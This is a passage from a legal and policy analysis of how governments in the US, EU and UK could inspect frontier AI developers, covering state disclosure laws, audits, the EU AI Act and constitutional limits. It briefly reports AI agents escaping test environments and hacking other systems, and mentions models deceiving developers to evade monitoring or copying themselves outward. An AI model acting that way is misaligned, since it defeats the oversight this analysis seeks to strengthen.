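California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require disclosure from large developers. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about any of this, but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

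The company must give the state two kinds of information that the public does not see. It must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. It must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. In California, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

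New York's attorney general's office could sue the hypothetical developer if its executives violated the company's own framework, but the office would first have to learn of the violation. The company writes the quarterly summary itself, and executives who consider the test worthless could dismiss it there in one sentence. Neither statute entitles the office to request the test log behind the summary.

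The incident reports would not help either, because the state laws define an incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a materialised catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's visa applications probably fit none of these. Nobody was hurt, the State Department processed none of the forms, and the public account does not describe the model deceiving its developer. So the event probably falls outside the state laws, which carry penalties. The task force's directive covers it but states no penalty.

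New York's choice of a financial regulator is promising because the department already employs professional examiners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules under the act as broad, and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that the new office will hold the rulemaking power. However, the department's right to examine banks comes from banking law, and the legislature put the RAISE Act in the general business law. Under the act's reporting provisions, the office reviews incident reports, may pass them to other agencies, and publishes an annual summary starting in 2028. The attorney general sues over most violations.

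Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, and it must pay its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement identifies the company's owners, offices and contact people, but it also "shall contain all the information required by the office". The office might use that clause to require a list of the models in internal use. A developer would reply that the legislature wanted only ownership and contact details, and that a regulator can't use a registration form to conduct an examination. A court might well agree, so a legislature that wants the list should require it in the statute.

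Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. These sums are enough to make lawyers careful about a published document, but probably not to change a decision about a model worth billions.

### Audits required by law

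Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, using nearly the same definitions and thresholds as California's and New York's laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the audits begin in January 2028.

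Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

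The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover whether the senior people responsible for the controls have the power to do their jobs. An auditor doing that properly would ask who can overrule the head of safety and have a good chance of finding the memo in the hypothetical case. The framework must also cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, so the auditor could not dismiss the matter as out of scope.

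But the audit checks the company against the law's requirements and the company's own framework, so it may find no deviation if that framework lets executives reject a test. The company also chooses an auditor every year, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired some reason to be lenient.

The state's own access is weak. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials may request access to the report, but the act still permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The act also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' notes from public records requests if they "come into the possession" of officials. The legislature evidently expected that officials might obtain these papers but gave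 them no right to demand them, although in a lawsuit the attorney general could ask a court to order their production. A short amendment giving officials the full report and the working papers, as banking law does, would strengthen the act more than a larger fine.

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces penalties with the same $1 million and $3 million limits as in New York. Failing to file the disclosure statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. The act sets no separate penalty for withholding a document from the auditor, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit done without the document did not meet the law's requirements.

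The Illinois act, like California's, also protects staff who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. The head of safety in the hypothetical case could take the memo straight to the attorney general. This is the only way the memo could reach the state without going through the company or its auditor, and it depends on someone being willing to risk their career despite the legal protection against retaliation.

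Other legislators are considering mandatory audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act is another federal proposal, and a California proposal of December 2026 would put auditors inside the companies. None of these proposals was law in early December, and Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board and the House proposals of November 2026 had not been enacted either. No federal statute yet gives an official the right to examine a frontier developer's risk management.

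Congress may start from the state laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in the same week as the Obernolte and Trahan draft, calls for "reverse federalism", in which federal law adopts recent and pending state laws. This would spare developers from complying with several regimes at once, but it would also carry over the gap in the state laws unless Congress gave officials a right to see the underlying papers. Illinois has protected its audits to some extent. A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated, but the state may designate only a standard that requires equivalent independent audits. Congress could still override the act outright.

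### The European Commission's powers

Among laws written for AI, the European Union's AI Act goes furthest in giving inspectors a legal right of access. It applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it against them since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the act requires a developer to keep, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Such a request resembles a bank examiner's letter, although an examiner may also ask about unsound practices that break no rule.

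Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It may do so when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures.

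The Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses information, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the limit is $600 million, which is 600 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

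Articles 91 and 92 don't let officials enter a developer's offices or interview its staff. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms and require explanations of their algorithms. At the hypothetical developer, the Commission could ask for every internal assessment in which a model crossed a threshold, and a truthful answer would include the failed test. But it couldn't use these articles to question the head of safety and the executives separately, as bank examiners could.

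The Commission is already using its new position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

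Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover this testing. Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The second exclusion seems to cover an agent that escapes from a test environment before release.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a temporary trial, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, that is meant to gather data on a system's intended use. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but if it escaped from a simulation, the company testing it can argue that the test was meant to stay inside. On the wording alone, companies have a respectable case that the exclusion covers the escapes themselves.

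The Commission has a stronger case if it starts from the models these companies already sell in Europe. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure, and how a company contains its tests is evidence of how well it does both. The Commission could then investigate the test environments without first deciding whether each experiment was exempt.

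That approach would not work for a developer that never releases anything. The act's preamble suggests that a model is not placed on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that do not affect anyone's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. Company C in the earlier table, which sells nothing and uses its models for its own research, would probably be outside the Commission's reach. The hypothetical developer could try the same argument for its unreleased model.

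### Access as a condition of operating

A bank cannot avoid such questions by keeping a product in-house, because examiners can review everything it does as a condition of its charter, the licence it needs to operate. In the UK, taking deposits as a business without permission is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and firms with permission must answer the regulators' questions.

Making access a condition of operating changes who has to act in a dispute. New York has to sue a developer, prove a violation and collect a fine while the developer continues training. A bank in a dispute with its supervisor, by contrast, has to resolve it if it wants to keep growing. New York and Illinois do require developers to have a current filing to operate lawfully, but the filing consists mostly of names, addresses and a fee.

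British financial regulators have a power that would suit a new agency with few experts of its own. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm, on a question that the regulator sets. The regulator must approve the expert, or it can appoint one directly and charge the firm. It does not have to allege a breach first. Other companies that have worked for the firm on the same subject must help the expert. If the firm refuses to cooperate, a court can treat the refusal like contempt.

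In a skilled person review, as in an Illinois audit, a private expert goes through the company's papers at the company's expense, but the regulator has more control. The British regulator sets the question, has the final say over who the expert is and receives the report, whereas in Illinois the statute sets the question, the company picks the expert and the state reads a redacted copy. If the British regulator heard rumours of the rejected weapons test, it could commission a review of that one decision. Finding an expert would be difficult for AI, since few organisations are able to judge such a test, and those few often depend on the developers for access or income.

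Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants have the strongest access. They work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), have offices at the plant and are there most working days. The NRC's rules require the plant's owner to provide the office space free of charge. The owner must also give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have complied with the security and safety procedures. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Obstruction can lead to daily fines, and ultimately the NRC can suspend or revoke the plant's licence. (An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its rules wholesale, so these details may change.)

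An inspector with an employee's access does not have to know what to ask for. A resident inspector at the hypothetical developer might hear about the rejected test in a meeting or notice the model in use on a research team's screens, even if the executives had kept no minutes of their decision. But a reactor's design changes slowly and its control room is in one place, while a developer's important events happen in code and messages spread over several sites. The inspector would therefore need access to the developer's computer systems, which would be far more intrusive and a far greater security risk than a desk at a nuclear plant.

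No frontier developer is subject to any of these three arrangements for its AI work, but the arrangements suggest how a statute might be designed. It could make the right to train or use the largest models conditional on examination, and let the agency commission outside experts while it builds up its own staff. The agency could add resident inspectors later if it found that reading documents and making occasional visits was not enough.

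### Access through banks and insurers

Some officials already have a right to inspect technology companies because banks depend on them. Using this right requires no new AI law, so it may be the quickest way for a government to gain access to a developer, though only to a limited part of it.

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 covers services that outside companies perform for banks. Bank agencies may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The statute lists tasks such as posting interest and preparing statements, and adds "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Processing loan files with a language model could plausibly count, although a developer might dispute this for a general-purpose tool that the bank has adapted itself. If the developer refused to cooperate, the agency's simplest response would be to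 tell the bank that it may not rely on a supplier that cannot be inspected.

Inspections can be awkward when a company isn't used to them. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported on an early visit to a technology company, in which Federal Reserve examiners went to an Amazon office in Virginia to review the company's cloud service. Amazon let them read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but not take anything away. Bank staff are used to examiners, but a technology company meeting them for the first time is likely to bargain over every document. An AI developer worried about its secrets would probably do the same.

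The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more explicit. European financial authorities designate the technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector and assign each one a lead overseer. The overseer can demand records, ask the supplier's representatives for explanations and inspect its premises. If a supplier refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover until it complies, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is about $550,000 a day, or roughly $100 million over six months.

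The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. So DORA already covers some companies in the same corporate groups as AI developers, though only as suppliers to finance. DORA also requires any bank or insurer that uses outside technology for a critical or important function to have a contract that gives both itself and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. A developer that wants this business must accept these terms, whether or not it is on the list.

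The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier, and the financial regulators can then make rules for it, demand information, commission skilled person reviews and, ultimately, bar it from serving financial firms. The Treasury designated no suppliers in the first year, so the regime had no effect. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

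All three regimes exist to keep financial services running. An inspector could ask a developer how it would restore service after a failure, who can change the model that a bank uses, and whether an attacker could tamper with it. Some of the answers, especially those on security, would also be useful to an AI supervisor. But the rejected weapons test concerns a model that no bank has bought, so an inspector who asked about it would have trouble explaining how it related to the bank's services. Financial regulators could teach AI developers what an examination is like and lend staff to a new agency, but they could not do that agency's job.

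### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who may demand what | Trigger | Cost of refusing | Does it cover AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No official; auditors report to a board committee | None | None stated | Six signatories, by promise |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | States receive frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | A schedule, a release or a serious incident | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York | Yes; New York from January 2027 |
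| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor hired by the company sees what it reasonably needs; the state gets a redacted report | Every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission can demand information, the model and its source code | A need to assess compliance or investigate systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for models on the EU market; pre-release testing is disputed |
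| US Bank Service Company Act | Bank agencies can examine a service supplied to a bank | A bank uses the service | Mostly pressure through the bank | Possibly, for work done for banks |
| EU's DORA | A lead overseer can demand records and inspect premises | Designation as critical | Up to 1% of average daily turnover for each day, for six months | Google and Microsoft, through their cloud businesses |
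| UK critical third parties | Financial regulators can demand information and expert reviews | Designation by the Treasury | Public censure or a ban on serving financial firms | Nobody designated as of January 2026 |
| UK skilled person review | The regulator can require an expert report on a question it sets | The regulator's decision | Court action, as for contempt | No |
| US bank charter | Examiners can see all the bank's affairs and question staff under oath | None | Fines, limits on growth, loss of the charter | No |
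| Resident nuclear inspectors | Inspectors have the same access as plant employees | None | Daily fines, loss of the licence | No |

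## Constitutional and legal limits on inspection

A US statute that gave officials the kind of access to AI developers that bank examiners have to banks would probably face a constitutional challenge soon after it passed. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. Banks could invoke it too, but they rarely do. A bank accepts examination when it asks the government for a charter and deposit insurance. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that a business owner in a regulated industry "in effect consents to the restrictions placed upon him".

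AI developers have made no such bargain, so a developer that refused an inspector would have less to lose and better legal arguments than a bank would.

### When inspectors need a warrant

In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled for two men who had refused inspections. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant had refused to admit a housing inspector without a warrant. In *See v. Seattle*, a business owner had refused to open a locked warehouse for a fire inspector.

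In 1975 an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, kept him out of the work area. The Court again ruled for the business, although Congress had authorised such inspections without mentioning warrants.

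Under the ruling, an agency can get an inspection warrant without evidence of a violation if it shows that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria. The Justice Department, in a brief on later OSHA warrants, cited courts that had accepted random selection and high rates of working days lost to injury as criteria. An agency can also ask for the warrant *ex parte* (without telling the business), so that the inspection is still a surprise.

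Officials may not use administrative inspection warrants, which are easier to obtain than criminal search warrants, to investigate crimes. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an inspection warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace, as Inside Privacy explained in *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*.

Some "closely regulated" industries have so much government oversight that their owners cannot reasonably expect privacy, and inspectors may not need a warrant at all. The leading case began in 1982, when five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. He had neither the licence nor the record book that state law required, and the officers found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this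 kind:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute must do the job of a warrant. It has to tell owners that inspections will come and what they cover, and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance let police read hotel guest registers on demand, and a hotel owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the ordinance by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile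 junkyards. Banking is not on the list, probably because banks have had little reason to bring the question to the Court.

The general rule is settled. In *Hudson Shore Associates Ltd. P'ship v. New York* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, restated that a business must be able to get prior review and that the exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. It is less clear how a new industry comes within the exception. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit considered the case of a Kansas kennel that had to open its premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, and sent it back for the lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. According to the summary on animallaw.info, the relevant factors include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, and whether other jurisdictions have similar ones.

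### Demands for documents

Officials can demand a company's documents more easily than they can enter its building. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court let the Labor Department subpoena a newspaper company's records without showing probable cause. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it wrote that an agency can investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must have authority for the inquiry, the demand must be reasonably specific, and the information must be relevant. These tests are settled, and companies rarely defeat a subpoena under them. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its documents would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination covers only individuals.

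Relevance may be harder to show for AI than in other fields. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that drug inspectors and tax authorities routinely see confidential information, but that their authority depends on a decision about what companies must do. Governments have mostly not made that decision for AI. An agency with a vague duty to "monitor AI risk" would struggle to show why it needed a particular memo. If the statute required developers to manage named dangers, the agency could easily show that a memo about a failed weapons test was relevant.

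It is unclear how far the looser standard applies when officials want a continuous feed of data instead of a set of documents. In April 2026 a federal trial court upheld New York City rules that make ride-hailing companies report the time, driver and location of each trip, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in its brief on the appeal that the court misunderstood prior review and read the exception for closely regulated industries too broadly.

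Maine requires federally permitted lobster boats to carry GPS trackers. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the requirement under the *Burger* test, but the state acknowledges in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated, which an AI developer would not do. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative policy institute, argued in its *Thompson v. Wilson* brief that *Burger* permits inspections with a beginning and an end, but not surveillance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026 (Whittle, 2026). That refusal did not decide the merits, so an agency that wanted permanent access to a developer's logs would be taking a legal risk.

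Those logs may also contain users' conversations. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) warned that regulators were already collecting more data about individuals through companies such as Uber and Airbnb. An AI regulator could avoid much of this problem by having developers remove users' identities before examiners see the logs.

### One statute, drafted twice

Suppose Congress passed a law with this clause:

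> An officer of the AI agency may enter any premises of a large frontier developer at any time, without notice, and inspect any record, computer system or model. Anyone who refuses entry commits an offence punishable by a year in prison.

No court has ruled on such a law, so whether it would be upheld is uncertain. The agency would first argue that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. Its best support is a footnote in *Burger*, which quotes an earlier mining case. The Court thought it would be absurd if inspectors always needed warrants in a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, simply because its regulation was recent. In *Patel*, the Court also gave weight to danger when it distinguished hotels from industries that pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

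Nuclear plants operate under licences and detailed safety rules, while American AI developers are subject to a few recent disclosure laws. An inspection clause would probably not by itself make the AI industry closely regulated. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court said Los Angeles was wise not to argue that its hotel inspection ordinance made hotels closely regulated.

Even if the agency showed that AI development is closely regulated, the clause would have to meet the three conditions in *Burger*. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a substantial interest, but necessity is harder to show. Police need surprise to catch stolen cars that pass quickly through a junkyard, whereas a developer's test results and training logs usually exist in several copies, so surprise matters less. The clause would almost certainly fail the third condition, which requires limits on the officer's discretion, because it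 covers "any record" at "any time". If AI development is not closely regulated, the clause would fail under *Patel*, since a manager who refused entry could go to prison without any prior review of the demand.

A better draft would separate ordinary examinations from surprise visits:

1. Large developers must keep an inventory of their models, logs of dangerous-capability tests, and written reasons for any decision to set a test result aside.
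2. The agency examines every developer at least four times a year under a published plan. It chooses which models and teams to examine at random or by stated signs of risk.
3. For an ordinary examination, the agency sends a written demand that names the subject, the records and the staff it wants to question. The developer has five working days to object to an administrative law judge and pays no penalty before the ruling. It must preserve everything the demand covers in the meantime.
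4. For a surprise visit, the agency obtains a warrant *ex parte*, based on the plan or on specific evidence. The warrant limits the visit to working hours and to named places and systems.
5. Officers may enter without a warrant in an emergency, for example if a model is copying itself to outside computers.
6. The agency may not use these powers mainly to gather evidence for a prosecution.

This version would probably survive a constitutional challenge because it does not depend on the exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. Choosing models and teams at random matters because there are so few developers. OSHA can show neutrality by how it picks one workplace among thousands, but an AI agency would inspect every developer on its list, so a developer could object only to the agency's choice of what to examine.

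The agency would give up little. It could still obtain the memo about the rejected weapons test, and most companies would comply without objecting, as the Supreme Court assumed in both *Patel* and *Barlow's*. The main drawback is delay, since a rich developer could appeal each ruling. Congress could reduce the delay by requiring the company to hand over the undisputed records at once and by setting short deadlines for appeals.

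A state that copied the draft would also have to check its own constitution. New York's highest court rejected the exception for closely regulated industries under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), five years after *Burger*. Even so, an appeals court there let officials resume warrantless searches of licensed hemp shops in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026).

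### Trade secrets as property

The government may owe a company compensation even when a search is lawful, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides, and it objected that the agency could disclose the data or use them to assess competitors' products.

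Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data. Before 1972 the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so the company had no claim. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, and violating that guarantee would be a taking. After 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency could use companies' data, and a company that still applied for registration had accepted those terms.

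A legislature can't defeat every takings claim by announcing its disclosure terms in advance. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston held that publishing them would be a taking, because the companies got nothing in return except permission to keep selling a lawful product. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it refused to treat the ability to sell raisins as a special benefit from the government.

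Takings cases about trade secrets mostly concern publication or use by rivals, which destroys a secret's value. Examiners who read a training method and keep it confidential do not destroy that value, so ordinary examination would probably not be a taking. The risk of a taking would come from a leak, a published report or an outside expert who also works for a competitor. Compensation could then run to billions of dollars.

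Requiring physical access can also raise a takings problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. But it said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings when access is a condition of a licence or permit, and gave pharmaceutical and nuclear inspections as examples. A licensing law would therefore give an AI agency a stronger legal basis for using resident inspectors.

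### Compelled statements

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Requiring a company to hand over an existing memo raises little difficulty, since the company has already written it, and examining a model does not stop anyone from publishing it. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that even a system for licensing releases would probably be lawful. They add that an agency would need new authority from Congress, because courts no longer let agencies claim major powers under old statutes.

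Cases are harder when the law requires a company to write something new. Courts apply a lenient standard when a law requires factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own products, and a stricter one when it requires opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court in San Francisco blocked a California requirement that online services assess how their designs might expose children to harmful content. The court treated these assessments as compelled speech even though the services had to give them only to the state, on request.

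A developer could cite that ruling against a duty to write risk assessments. If the risk is biological weapons or stolen weights, the government could answer that it wants technical facts about a hazard. That answer would be weaker for harmful manipulation, where the assessment may depend on which of a model's lawful statements are considered harmful. A careful statute would require developers to disclose their test methods, results and decisions, and would leave examiners to form the opinions.

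Who receives the data also matters. In August 2026 a federal appeals court struck down a New York City law that forced delivery apps to share customers' details with restaurants because it was broader than necessary, according to Insurance Journal's *NYC Law on Sharing Food Delivery Apps' Data Unconstitutional* (2026). WLF (2026), an advocacy group, had filed a brief against the law that raised free-speech and privacy objections. In the ride-hailing case, where the data went to city officials, the trial court rejected the free-speech objection.

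Supervisors can also violate the First Amendment. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the association sue the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services for allegedly pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The same department now houses the state's AI office. An examiner who became stricter after a developer criticised the government would risk a similar suit.

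### Conditions on licences and contracts

A law that allowed very large training runs only under supervision would partly resemble the arrangement for banks, which accept supervision in exchange for permission to operate. That would help the government defend inspections in court, but a licence requirement alone would not be enough. Every business in Los Angeles needs a licence, and the Supreme Court still refused to treat hotels there as closely regulated. The Court has been more willing to treat businesses that way when the licence carries specific duties and the owner knows to expect inspections, as with gun dealers.

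The condition must also relate to the reason for the licence. In its cases on building permits, the Court requires a condition to be connected to the harm that the permit controls and roughly proportionate to it. Access to safety tests and security logs would easily meet these requirements, but a demand for a developer's correspondence with journalists would not.

Public contracts offer a narrower route to access. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Court reasoned that a Navy contractor who had agreed to let officials inspect his accounts had given up his claim to privacy in them, though it later vacated the judgment. A government could insist on comparable access to any model it buys. Its legal position would be weaker if it used a small contract to demand access to all of the developer's other work, and a company could avoid the condition by declining the sale.

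### Inspections under EU law

EU officials have no power under the AI Act to enter a developer's offices, but decades of competition cases show which limits would apply if they gained that power. The European Commission can inspect a company suspected of joining a cartel without a court's prior approval, unless national law requires that approval for the use of force. The decision ordering the inspection must state its subject and purpose, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts afterwards. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million for obstruction, over a broken seal on a door.

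The European Court of Human Rights has extended the right to respect for the home to business premises. EU courts require inspections to be proportionate and to stay within their stated subject. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice annulled two later inspections because the Commission had told its officials, before an earlier one, about a suspicion outside that inspection's subject.

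EU law allows routine inspections where the legislature has provided for them. The European Central Bank, for example, can inspect a bank without any evidence of an infringement, whereas competition inspectors need some before they arrive. The comparison with banks makes it reasonable to predict that the courts would accept routine inspections of AI developers too.

Two protections in EU law would limit what examiners could read and ask. Under *AM&S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Commission may not use a company's confidential communications about its defence with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. The rule excludes in-house lawyers, so it would not protect advice from an American developer's general counsel, although English law would. Under *Orkem* (1989), a company must supply facts and documents but need not answer a question in a way that admits an infringement.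 An official could therefore ask who saw the failed weapons test and when, but not why the company broke the law. American law gives companies no equivalent right.

### Foreign developers and state laws

An inspector's power to enter a building ends at the border unless the other country agrees. Bank supervisors have arrangements with their foreign counterparts for this, but AI supervisors have no comparable network. Governments can reach further with demands for records. American courts can order a company under their jurisdiction to produce records it controls, wherever its servers are. In the 1980s, they fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $1.8 million for producing records from its Caribbean branches too slowly, although local secrecy laws restricted disclosure.

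This works for an American developer with a data centre in Norway or a research office in London. Officials usually can't compel the developer's staff abroad to testify, but a statute could require the company to make them available. A Chinese developer with no American office may have no assets that an American court could seize. Chinese law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The practical sanction is to restrict the company's sales, which does little against a model whose weights anyone can download. The EU faces the same difficulty, though it requires most foreign developers that sell general-purpose models there to appoint a representative in the EU.

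State powers are even more limited. A New York inspector has no authority to enter an office in San Francisco, so New York would have to rely on filings, lawsuits and its control over business done in the state. Congress could take away even those powers. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would displace state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and give federal officials power to block releases. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

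Banking law offers a model for dividing oversight between the federal government and the states. Federal law reserves the examination of national banks largely to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could not demand those banks' records on his own authority, but could sue them to enforce state law. Congress could likewise give one federal agency the sole right to examine AI developers and leave the states free to sue them. A law that displaced the states' powers before a federal agency had examiners would leave developers with less oversight than they have now.

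## Carrying out an examination of an AI developer

If Congress passed the narrower of the two drafts, the first examination of a large developer would resemble a bank examination in most respects, from the plan and the opening letter to the final report. But some of the material examiners may need to see is dangerous in itself, so they should rank their requests from least to most intrusive and move to the next only if the previous one leaves a question open.

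An agency has reason to read a developer's written policies before it asks for interviews, tests or access to model weights. Reading a policy takes an afternoon and endangers nobody. Each additional person with access to the weights is someone a thief could bribe or trick, and interviews and tests take up the time of the staff who keep the models safe. If the developer objects to a later demand, an agency that has read the policies can also tell the judge exactly what it still doesn't know.

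If examiners look further only when a company's documents leave questions open, a company could avoid scrutiny by producing tidy but false documents. The agency should therefore also pick a few decisions at random each year and check them all the way down to the computer logs.

### Policies, board papers and test records

The developer in this example is the one whose executives set aside a failed weapons test and gave the model to their research staff. The examiners do not know this yet. They ask for the safety framework and its earlier versions, the inventory of models, a chart of who can overrule whom, and a year of papers and minutes from the board's risk committee. They also ask for the written safety argument behind the latest training run. OpenAI has taken the position that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement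 learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. A developer without such a document would have to explain why it has none.

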